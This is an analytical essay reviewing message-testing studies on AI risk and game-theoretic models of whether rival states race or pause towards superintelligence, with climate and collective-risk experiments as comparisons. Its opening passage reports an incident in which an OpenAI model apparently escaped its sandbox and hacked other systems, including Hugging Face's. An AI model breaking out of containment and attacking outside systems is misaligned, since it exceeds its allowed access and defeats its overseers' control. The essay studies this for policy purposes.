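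In the first round, Engagious based the case for worrying about catastrophe on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of this, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, people stopped seeing the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

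The incident may not explain all of the improvement, since Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. For instance, it dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants didn't believe about themselves, and argued instead that AI is dehumanising. Participants in the first round had supported all six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So a frightening story may make people take the danger more seriously, but it may not be needed to win their support for particular rules. Conservatives remained suspicious of "more regulation" in general, but were more open to the individual measures.

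Engagious also tested a "techno-optimistic" script arguing against safety rules, and it did badly. Participants didn't believe many of its promises about health, longevity, food and the economy, and they weren't persuaded that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. This is the closest any of these tests came to showing people a good AI future, but the picture was thin and was meant to support the argument against the rules. The researchers were also looking for a case in favour of those rules, so they had little reason to make the opposing script as strong as possible.

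### Extinction, jobs and children

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that extinction is a poor choice of danger for campaigners who want to frighten people about AI. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand action on AI risks. In October 2025, the team tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

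The researchers used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. The researchers used these choices to rank all the messages. This method avoids a common problem with ratings, where people often rate everything highly.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, which were the most consistent. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, and came last or second to last in most groups. People aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of six.

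Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and they have no personal experience to connect with a machine takeover. They think the second reason also limits the effect of *AI 2027*, because a scenario in which progress keeps accelerating feels unrealistic to most readers. If they are right, a detailed picture of catastrophe might persuade fewer people than its detail would suggest. But the experiment tested none of these explanations. It compared messages on different subjects and didn't vary how much detail they gave.

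The method also only ranks the 18 messages. The study had no control group that saw none of them, so it can't show whether any message made people more likely to act. Existential risk could come last even if every message did. None of the six themes was hopeful, either. In focus groups, the researchers found that people who worried about their jobs rarely thought of political action and often felt that retraining was their own responsibility. A message about jobs can therefore be compelling without leading anyone to contact their representative.

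Kestin and Soares (2026) found in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that a direct argument about extinction can influence people who choose to hear it. Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard in March 2026. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then presented him with counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed surveys both before and after the event, estimating the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies could proceed largely unimpeded.

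The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer, a third raised it, and 7% lowered it. People who had previously heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates the most, by 12 percentage points on average. None of the ten people who called themselves experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

This was a very unusual audience. People had chosen to spend an evening on a book about extinction, and before the talk 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% on a similar question about extinction. There was no comparison group at Harvard, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from people giving the answers they thought the speaker wanted. The speaker also analysed the results, with one other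 person.

The Harvard result is consistent with the findings of Trippenbach and colleagues. An hour of argument gives listeners time to raise doubts and hear replies, while a single sentence in an online survey doesn't. A message can also raise someone's estimate of a risk without making them want to do anything about it.

Opinion may also have changed since the messages were tested. A Quinnipiac University poll taken after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents still found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. People seem to find harm by other people easiest to believe in, even when most say they are worried about human survival.

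### Imagining a good future

None of these AI experiments asked anyone to imagine a good future in detail. Climate researchers have asked people to do this, and climate change is a reasonable comparison because it is also a global danger that no country can deal with alone.

*The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All* (Daysh, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with Americans who accepted that people contribute to climate change. One group imagined a future in which the world had largely dealt with the problem, and another imagined one in which it hadn't. Each group saw ten pictures, such as solar panels or a dying coral reef, and participants chose the three that best fitted the future they imagined. They then wrote about that future for at least three minutes. A control group skipped the task, and the second experiment added another control group that thought about the present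 state of the climate.

Afterwards, everyone rated their hope, fear and intention to take part in eight kinds of climate action, such as saving energy, signing petitions and joining protests. The table shows the average scores on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Group | Hope | Fear | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (413 people): good future | 3.62 | 3.80 | 4.01 |
| Study 1: bad future | 3.06 | 4.15 | 3.80 |
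| Study 1: no task | 3.40 | 3.81 | 3.63 |
| Study 2 (444 people): good future | 3.74 | 3.39 | 3.62 |
| Study 2: bad future | 2.79 | 4.40 | 3.96 |
| Study 2: present day | 2.85 | 4.22 | 3.93 |
| Study 2: no task | 3.18 | 3.43 | 3.35 |

Imagining a good future increased people's intentions to act in the first study (b = 0.19) but had no overall effect in the second (b = −0.02). Daysh and colleagues attribute the difference to opposing effects through hope and fear. Imagining a good future made people more hopeful, and hopeful people were more willing to act. In the second study, it also made people less afraid, although frightened people were more willing to act too. The gain through hope (0.11) and the loss through fear (0.12) roughly cancelled out.

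By contrast, imagining a bad future in Study 2 raised intentions by 0.23 through fear and lowered them by 0.09 through loss of hope. In both studies, intentions correlated more strongly with fear than with hope. The correlations in Study 2 were 0.48 for fear and 0.18 for hope.

The figures for b measure how far the good-future group was from the average of three groups, one of which had just imagined a disaster, so they don't directly compare the good-future group with people who did no task. In Study 2, people in the good-future group were about as afraid as people who did no task (3.39 and 3.43 in the table), and much less afraid than those who had thought about a bad future or the present day. Their intentions were 0.27 higher than those of people who did no task, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

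The second study suggests that thinking about the danger, even just in the present, motivates people at least as much as a hopeful exercise does, but it doesn't show that the hopeful exercise makes them complacent. The group that thought about today's climate scored 3.93, almost the same as the group that imagined a disaster. One possible reason is that climate change is already frightening. AI catastrophe is mostly still in the future, so thinking about AI today might frighten people less.

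Climate change and AI also differ in what a good future implies. Participants in the climate studies imagined a world that had dealt with climate change, whereas a good future with AI need not include any safety measures. Someone who imagines cheap energy and a cure for Alzheimer's might conclude that AI companies should move faster. A picture that shows people reaching those benefits through inspections and limits could have the opposite effect. This is another reason a theory of transition matters, since without one a reader can't tell whether caution helps to bring about the good future or only delays it.

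A much larger climate experiment shows that the effect of a message also depends on what researchers measure. Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer to home raised belief in it the most, by 2.3%. Support for climate policies rose most, by 2.6%, among people who wrote a letter for a child to read as an adult, explaining what they were doing to keep the planet habitable. Information meant to arouse negative emotions most increased people's sharing of a climate message on social media, by 12.1%.

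The researchers also gave people a dull task that paid for real trees if they kept at it. None of the interventions increased the number of trees, and several reduced it. A frightening message can therefore get people to share it without getting them to make more of an effort. The letter is harder to classify as hopeful or frightening, because it asks people to think about someone they care about and what they owe that person.

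To test this directly for AI, researchers would give some people a detailed description of a good future reached through an agreement, others an equally detailed description of a catastrophe, and others a list of benefits with little detail. They would then ask whether people supported limits that both their own country and its rivals would have to accept. Each of the experiments above leaves out at least one part of this test.

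### From opinions to votes and treaties

It is easy to say yes to regulation in a survey, and until recently few Americans cared enough about AI for it to influence their votes. In December 2025, only 7% named it among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. By October 2026 the share had risen to 21%, the largest increase of any issue Navigator Research had followed that year. AI was about as important to people as crime and taxes, but far behind the cost of living, which 61% named.

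This matters because politicians have little reason to follow public opinion on a subject that few voters care about. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that officials and interest groups mostly decide policy on such subjects, so campaigns should try to make AI more important to voters. If so, a message that moves people from mild to strong support may matter more than one that wins over opponents, since only about one American in ten opposes safety standards. None of the AI experiments measured whether people voted differently, gave money or contacted anyone afterwards.

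Voters who do care may not know whom to vote for. Labow reports that 39% of Americans trust neither party to do a good job on AI, and that among the rest, those with a preference split almost equally between the Democrats and the Republicans. Large majorities in both parties want the government to keep AI under human control, so that aim hasn't given either party an obvious advantage.

Support for rules at home also doesn't imply support for an agreement with other countries. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international regulation to national regulation. But in the two countries that matter most for an AI race, Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Respondents were judging hypothetical proposals about AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, though, and might answer differently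 about superintelligence.

Worry about a rival can also lead people to support an agreement. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups objected that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

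## How beliefs about the prize and the danger change an AI race

Two governments that both want a binding agreement on AI may still fail to reach one, because each must consider what would happen if it kept its word and its rival didn't. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, has two standard models of this problem.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Trust doesn't help, because a government certain of its rival's restraint would still gain by racing. In a trust game, each side likes joint restraint best but will hold back only if it expects the other to do so. Inspectors can help a lot here, because neither side has a reason to cheat once it knows the other is complying.

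*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the case for racing as a game between two countries before arguing against it. Each country scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it scores 4 and its rival scores 0. A country therefore scores higher by racing whether its rival is cautious (4 instead of 3) or races too (2 instead of 0). But both score lower if they both race than if neither does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

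Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the AI race is a trust game. People who want to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a race would also raise the risk of war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy, so two governments that care about survival should prefer joint restraint.

Either description could be right, depending on how large the prize looks, how much of it the loser would get, and how bad a catastrophe would be. A picture of the future can change beliefs about all three.

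### A model with two states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, describe two states that each choose once, at the same time, whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. There are three possible results for a state:

- A safe win is worth 1.
- A safe loss, in which the rival wins and keeps control of its AI, is worth 1 − W. W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the winner takes everything and the loser gets nothing, and at W = 0 the loser is just as well off as the winner.
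- Loss of control is worth −C to both states, whichever of them caused it. C compares the harm with the prize, so C = 4 means that a catastrophe is four times as bad as winning is good.

The variable s is the chance that the winner keeps control of its AI. Roussel and colleagues set it at 0.85 for a state that races, which means a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. For a state that pauses, s is 1. "Pause" is slightly misleading, because in the equations a state that pauses still moves towards superintelligence, slowly enough to remove all the risk, and can still win.

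In Roussel and colleagues' model, how much racing improves a state's chance of winning depends on σ, the technological uncertainty. When σ is small, capability and haste largely decide who wins. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. With s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5, so the odds are multiplied by about 4.5. If two equally capable states make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one of them races, its chance rises to 82%.

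A state's expected payoff is then:

EU = P(win) × [s_own − (1 − s_own)C] + P(lose) × [s_rival(1 − W) − (1 − s_rival)C]

Only the winner's caution counts, because the model ends as soon as one state builds superintelligence.

### When pausing pays

Suppose the rival pauses. Call a state's chance of winning P if it pauses too, and P_race if it races. Pausing gives it P + (1 − P)(1 − W). Racing gives it P_race[s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − P_race)(1 − W). Subtracting one from the other shows that pausing is at least as good when

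P_race(1 − s)(1 + C) ≥ W(P_race − P)

The left side is the chance that racing ends in catastrophe, multiplied by what the state would lose, which is the prize (1) plus the harm (C). The right side is the extra chance of winning, multiplied by the advantage of being the winner. Since P_race = P/(P + (1 − P)e^(−B)), this becomes

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))P_lose/(1 − s) − 1

where P_lose is 1 − P, the state's chance of losing when both sides do the same.

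Now suppose the rival races. Pausing lowers the state's chance of winning from P to P_pause, and the same steps give P_pause(1 − s)(1 + C) ≥ sW(P − P_pause), or

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)P_lose/(1 − s) − 1

Misprints in two intermediate lines of the paper's appendix make the derivation hard to follow, but both final formulas are correct.

The numbers in the rest of this discussion of the model are calculated from these formulas and don't appear in the paper. The table covers two equally capable states. Each row gives two values of C, and the states are in a trust game when C is between them.

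| Assumptions | Racing is always better below C = | Pausing is always better above C = |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, 15% risk | 1.59 | 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1, 15% risk | 0.81 | 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2, 15% risk | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, 5% risk | 2.93 | 5.2 |

If the winner takes everything, a joint pause can last only when a catastrophe would be at least 1.59 times as bad as winning would be good. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, a pause can last even when a catastrophe would be slightly less bad than winning would be good.

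The third row shows the effect of σ. Roussel and colleagues interpret a larger σ as more doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and conclude that such doubt makes a pause easier. But in their equations one of the two states always wins, so σ describes how much luck affects which one it is. A state gains less by rushing when luck matters more.

In a trust game, fear can partly replace trust. At W = 1 and C = 2, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79% likely to pause too. At C = 4, 31% is enough. A government terrified of losing control can therefore accept much weaker inspections than one that is only worried.

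Equal states are the simplest case, but one side often leads. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both sides made the same choice, with W = 1 and C = 2. The leader does best to pause even if the other side races, because it will probably win anyway and racing would add to the risk. The follower does best to race, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion". Convincing the leader of the danger would not be enough here. A hopeful picture of the future might do more good among the follower's officials, if it led them to expect a decent life after losing.

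### What a bigger prize does

A company or government that promotes superintelligence usually describes a larger prize, such as faster growth or cures for more diseases. Suppose two equal states in a trust game start at C = 4 and W = 1. A persuasive picture of the future then triples both states' estimate of the prize but doesn't change their view of the danger. Because C measures the danger relative to the prize, it falls from 4 to 1.33, which is below the threshold of 1.59, so the race returns.

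The table gives one state's expected payoff in each situation. Each row uses its own prize as the unit, so payoffs are comparable only within a row.

| Beliefs | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 4, W = 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| C = 1.33, W = 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| C = 1.33, W = 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.35 |

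In the middle row, a state does slightly better by racing than by pausing, even if its rival is sure to pause. The states are in a prisoner's dilemma, although the technology has not changed.

In the bottom row, the same picture also leads both states to believe that the loser would keep 30% of the larger prize, for instance because there would be plenty for everyone, and a joint pause becomes stable again. A slightly smaller share would also work, since W only has to fall below about 0.90. Whether a hopeful picture helps or harms therefore depends on whether it makes the prize look bigger or better shared.

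A simpler model from the research organisation RAND leads to the same conclusion by another route. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give the country that develops AGI first a payoff of A and the other country B. If either country speeds up by neglecting safety, both pay a cost c. A country that doesn't speed up has a chance x, below 50%, of beating one that does. Speeding up is always the better choice if

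(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and otherwise the countries are in a trust game. Take x = 0.2, A = 10, B = 0 and c = 2. The left side is 3, so both countries speed up. Adding 100 to both A and B makes everyone vastly richer and changes nothing, because only the gap between them counts. Raising B alone from 0 to 4 brings the left side down to 1.8 and makes restraint possible.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, disagrees about how much losing matters. In its model, nobody gets superintelligence if both sides pause. An agreement can then last if the risk of doom is greater than V/(V + D), where V is the value of winning and D is the harm of doom. The risk has to be above 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, above 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and above 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Tripling V in the second case would raise the required risk from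 10% to 25%, so a bigger prize makes agreement harder in this model too.

That formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose. The difference arises because the two sources define a pause differently. Under the agreement in the LessWrong post, nobody wins, so a state that trusts its rival need not fear losing. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, two states that pause are still competing, at a safer speed, and either may lose. An agreement that only slows the race therefore has to reassure each side about coming second.

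### More to lose

A brighter picture of the future gives governments more reason to be careful, because a catastrophe would destroy more, and some people expect them to act more carefully as a result. Both states in the model count the lost prize as part of the damage from a catastrophe, but a bigger prize also gives them more reason to win.

Setting C at 0 isolates this effect. A state then loses only the prize in a catastrophe, so a catastrophe is exactly as bad for it as total defeat. If its rival pauses, racing raises the state's chance of winning from 50% to 82% but brings a 12% chance of catastrophe (15% of 82%). If the winner takes everything, the expected gain of 32% of the prize outweighs the expected loss of 12% of it, so the state should race. The size of the prize doesn't matter, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison.

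The share of the prize that depends on winning, W, does matter. The gain from racing is 32% multiplied by W, so a joint pause is stable only if W is at most 0.39, meaning the loser keeps at least 61% of what the winner gets. The prospect of a brighter future gives both states a stronger reason for care if W is below this threshold, but pushes them towards racing if W is above it, unless they also come to see the danger as worse.

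The Cold War slogan "better dead than Red" is an extreme example of this thinking. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who think this way might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. Someone who considers defeat as bad as extinction is at W = 1 and C = 0, where the race is hard to stop. Such a person could picture a good future very vividly and want to race because of it.

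### What the equations leave out

The two states in the model share the same beliefs about the danger, but real governments may disagree, and the less worried one can restart the race alone. Suppose W = 1, and one government thinks C is 4 while the other thinks it is 1.2. The second will race whatever the first does. Once the first realises this, its best reply is to race too, despite its fears. A hopeful story that only one side believes could be worse than one that both believe, if it makes the prize seem bigger without mentioning the loser.

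The model also makes pausing unrealistically attractive, because a pause removes all risk of catastrophe and the delay does no harm. A real pause would leave some risk, and people would die of diseases that faster progress might have cured. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third choice, continuing development with more attention to safety, but they suspect that this would be rational for a state only in very particular circumstances.

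They also treat each state as a single decision-maker. A president who faces an election in two years may care more about looking strong than about a danger ten years away, and company chiefs want prizes of their own. A pause would probably be harder with more than two serious competitors. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found in a 2016 model that extra teams can increase the danger, and that teams may take more risks when they know how much progress their rivals have made.

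Abraham and colleagues also extended their model to a series of rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. Countries that go slowly may earn more in each round than countries that rush, for example from products that people trust. Suppose the temptation to rush exceeds the shared risk by 1 unit. If there is a 10% chance of AGI in each round, going slowly has to bring only 0.11 units more per round than rushing to make restraint stable. If the chance is 50%, it has to bring a full unit more. Modest benefits from cautious AI could thus sustain an agreement while AGI seems distant, but would be less effective as it approached. Root (2026) also analysed a series of games in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, and found that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

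Roussel and colleagues cite expert warnings, opinion polls and government summits since 2023 to argue that people see AI as more dangerous than before, which would bring a stable pause closer. Their evidence shows growing concern. But C is a ratio, and investors and governments now expect much more from AI than they did in 2023. If the imagined prize has grown as fast as the imagined danger, C hasn't changed.

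### The case for racing anyway

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the beliefs needed for a treaty would also destroy it. If governments took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it, they would also realise that a few months' delay could leave them behind permanently. Each would then fear that the other was about to break the agreement and race ahead. In the model, these beliefs would raise both C and W.

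The writer Hunter Ash, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, makes a different argument. Countries can build nuclear weapons without using them, and so deter each other. With AGI, Ash writes, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action", and a country that has held back can't retaliate after its rival has won. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%. The post replies that this figure assumes doom is no worse than winning is good, which few people believe about extinction. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Ash's other objection, that a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce.

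The strongest case for racing concerns enforcement. In a trust game, a government has a reason to pause only if it has some confidence that its rival will pause too. If it is certain that the rival will race, and W = 1, its best reply is to race whenever C is below 8.9. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they argue that the opponent's choice isn't fixed and that one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to do the same.

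It is uncertain whether China is racing towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think it doesn't yet appear to be, and point out that much of the talk of a race comes from American sources, including technology companies that want lighter regulation. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is. A government that wrongly believes its rival is racing can turn a trust game into a real race by acting on that belief.

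Aschenbrenner also recommends racing for the sake of safety. He argues that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to make its AI safe, then negotiate from a position of strength. Such a country resembles the leader in the model, who is far enough ahead to pause. Rendall and colleagues object that China might start a war before the United States got that far ahead, and that an American government with a lead might not use it for safety. Sarah Kreps defends faster development for a different reason, that it could make relations between great powers more stable. Her essay is in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

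The winner might also gain less than either side expects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being slightly ahead would let a country dominate its rivals. If AI improves gradually, total dominance might require a lead of many steps, and rivals could prevent such a lead by stealing the leader's models, training their own on its outputs or sabotaging its data centres. In their first revision to account for the dangers of racing, they lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1. That change alone leaves a prisoner's dilemma, because racing still has the higher payoff whether the rival races (1 rather than 0) or holds back (4 rather than 3). Their case against racing also depends on the prize being smaller or on restraint influencing the rival.

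### Groups facing a shared disaster

Experiments show how real people, rather than the perfectly rational states in equations, behave when a group has to pay to prevent a disaster. Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, players could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept the money they had left. If it fell short, everyone risked losing all their remaining money.

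Half of the ten groups reached the target when the chance of losing everything was 90%, compared with one in ten at 50% and none at 10%. The players had good reason to behave differently. A player who contributed a fair share of €20 was certain to keep the other €20 if the group reached the target. A player who gave nothing and saw the group fail kept an average of €4 at the highest risk, but €36 at the lowest.

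Greater danger therefore made people cooperate more, as the race model predicts for a larger C. But half the groups still didn't cooperate enough when they faced a 90% chance of losing everything. Unlike governments, these players couldn't talk to one another.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 German students into groups of ten and gave each student money to buy poker chips for the group. Each student's first ten chips cost €0.10 each, and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. The students could communicate before buying by proposing a group target and pledging an amount, but the pledges were not binding.

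When the threshold and the loss were both known, eight of ten groups avoided the disaster. Another ten groups knew the threshold but not the loss, which a computerised wheel would set between €10 and €20, and all of them succeeded. But when the wheel set the threshold, between 100 and 200 chips, all 20 groups failed, whether or not they knew the size of the loss. They proposed higher targets than the successful groups, about 167 chips on average instead of about 150, but then bought fewer than 80.

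The prices explain why. When the threshold is known to be 150, a student who expects the others to bring the total to 135 can prevent a €15 loss by buying the last 15 chips for €6. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The student who buys it gains €0.15 from the lower risk, plus the usual €0.05, but the expensive chips cost €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so an uncertain threshold turns a trust game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

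This is discouraging for AI because nobody knows how capable a system has to be before people lose control of it, so each government can tell itself that a slightly more capable system is probably safe. Participants in the experiments cooperated well without knowing how bad the disaster would be, as long as they knew what would cause it. A clear and credible limit on what anyone should build may therefore help an agreement more than a detailed account of life after a catastrophe.

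Groups don't need to know the limit exactly. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups succeed when the range of uncertainty is small and fail when it is large, with a sharp dividing line between the two. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* found that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none, though often not enough.

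Hope may still help people persevere. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes another game about a shared risk, in which groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Cooperative players coped better when the group fell behind on its investments, while committed free riders ignored these messages.

None of these games had a winner. A player who refused to contribute saved a few euros but couldn't gain power over the rest of the group. The games show how people respond to a common danger when W is close to 0. An AI race with a large winner's advantage would be harder to stop.

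### How much risk a better future is worth

Even if rivals could trust each other completely, they would still have to decide how much danger to accept to get AI's benefits. The economist Charles Jones studied this choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) for a whole society that isn't in a race. In one example, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. Whether to accept that risk depends on how much people value extra income compared with staying alive.

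Jones first assumes log utility, which means that every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing. A year of life is worth 6 units at the start, and each year of growth adds 0.1. Continuing is worthwhile as long as this gain exceeds the 1% yearly risk of extinction multiplied by the value of a year of life. At the start, 1% of 6 is only 0.06, so people accept the risk. After 40 years a year of life is worth 10 units, and 1% of 10 is 0.1, so they should stop. By then they are about 55 times richer and have run roughly a one-in-three chance of extinction.

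One version of the "more to lose" argument does work. People become more cautious as they get richer, because their lives are better and extra money adds less. But this caution comes from benefits they already have, and a promise of wealth after taking a risk gives them a reason to take the risk.

According to *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025), Jones found that explosive growth is worth an existential risk only if people's preferences are close to log utility, or if they expect AI to lengthen their lives considerably. Most people probably value extra wealth less than log utility implies, especially once they are rich. Jones later estimated that spending at least 1% of GDP every year to reduce catastrophic risk from AI would be worthwhile.

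The prospect of a longer life changes the calculation because the possible gain and the possible loss are both years of life. A rich person may see little point in risking death for more money, but could reasonably risk the years they have left to gain many more. Suppose someone has 40 years left, would have 80 if AI went well, and cares only about how many years they can expect to live. They would accept up to a 50% chance of immediate death, because a 50% chance of 80 years also gives them 40 expected years. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept a much lower risk, because extinction would prevent those lives too.

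Cures for disease and ageing are among the most popular promises in hopeful accounts of AI, so they may also be the most likely to justify recklessness. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that building superintelligence quickly could decide whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives almost forever. The author replied that most government officials don't take this into account, although the heads of AI companies might. The commenter expected officials to start thinking about life extension at about the same time as they started to take extinction seriously.

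## Positive visions designed to make cooperation easier

A hopeful picture of AI can slow a race if it persuades each side that losing would still leave it well off. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology, based a political strategy on this idea, which he called "Paretotopian goal alignment". Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A Paretotopia is a future so much better for nearly everyone that people who disagree about almost everything else would want to reach it.

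### Why abundance might make fighting pointless

Drexler's essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024) starts with two parties dividing a fixed amount of resources, so whatever one gains, the other loses. Ordinary growth barely changes this. If two equal parties see the total grow by 50% and one takes 90% of the new total, the other ends up with less than a third of what it had before.

Drexler thinks AI could automate research and production so thoroughly that total resources grow a thousandfold. A party whose share fell from half to 10% would then still have 200 times as much as before. Extra resources also matter less to those who already have plenty, so taking 90% would be only slightly better than taking half. Trying to take that much could start a war and destroy everything both sides stood to gain. Drexler concludes that each party does best to seek a division the others would accept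 as reasonably fair.

A simple example, which isn't Drexler's own, shows the size of the effect. Two sides start with 1 unit of resources each and have log utility, so a side with q units scores ln q (the natural logarithm). Today's level therefore scores zero, and each doubling is worth the same. AI raises the total to 1,000 units, and the winner takes 90%. The winner scores ln 900, or 6.80, and the loser scores ln 100, or 4.61. The winner's advantage W is the share of the winner's gain that the loser misses, which is 1 − 4.61/6.80, or 0.32.

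| Total after AI | Winner's score | Loser's score | W | Highest risk of conflict worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.20 | 0 | 1 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 6.80 | 4.61 | 0.32 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.71 | 11.51 | 0.16 | 4% |

For the last column, suppose a side can have half the total peacefully or try for 90%, and that a conflict would put both sides back where they are today. Trying for 90% is worthwhile if the risk of conflict is below 27% when the total is 10, or below 4% when the total is 1,000,000.

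The winner is 2.2 points ahead of the loser in every row because it always has nine times as much. W falls only because both sides gain more. Growth in this example increases what a catastrophe would destroy without increasing the benefit of winning rather than losing, so it also avoids the problem that a bigger prize can encourage racing. In the race model of Roussel and colleagues, two equal states could sustain a joint pause at any W up to 0.39, even if a catastrophe cost them only the prize. In this example, W falls below that level once the total passes about 330 units.

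All of this depends on the loser getting a share of the growth. If the loser stays at 1 unit and the winner takes the rest, W is 1 however large the total is. The gap between winner and loser also widens, from 2.2 points at a total of 10 to 13.8 at 1,000,000, so each side has more at stake. A loser left with nothing does even worse, because ln q has no lower limit as q approaches zero. Promising a thousandfold increase without saying who gets it could therefore make a race fiercer.

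Drexler admits in a footnote that log utility is unrealistic over such a wide range. Log utility implies that going from $100 million to $200 million a year is worth as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000, but most people who now have $100,000 would care far more about the smaller change. Correcting for this strengthens the argument, because it makes a very large share even less attractive.

But the argument also requires decision-makers to consider the whole thousandfold increase at once. Even at 10% a year, which would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards, that much growth would take about 70 years. A government that plans five years ahead would face a long series of choices like Drexler's 50% example, in which greed is still worthwhile, and never one like those in the second or third row.

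### What abundance can't supply

*Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) points out that even in a world of plenty, only one person can come first in a contest. Drexler's answer is that everyone could become much richer while keeping their present rank. In a 2018 talk, he imagined billionaires building starships while the poorest people on Earth had only orbital spacecraft.

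That might satisfy people who want to keep their position, but not those who want to overtake someone. Two governments that both want to lead the world can't both succeed. Suppose leading is worth as much to each of them as a tenfold increase in resources. With a total of 1,000 units, W rises from 0.32 to 0.49, which is high enough to restart the race if a catastrophe means losing only the prize. With 1,000,000 units, W is 0.28, so enough abundance can outweigh a fixed desire for status.

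Security is a harder problem, because a winner with nine times the loser's resources might use them to take the rest. Roussel and colleagues describe a high W as a race in which the loser faces "geopolitical subordination", and no amount of consumption makes up for that. Drexler replies that technology could make defence much easier than attack, so that one country's wealth would no longer threaten another. Countries could then escape the security dilemma, in which each builds weapons to defend itself and the other sees them as a threat.

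Drexler says that this claim is central to his proposal and needs more research. Before anyone has built superintelligence, governments would have to believe that it will favour defence, and a government that guessed wrong could lose its independence.

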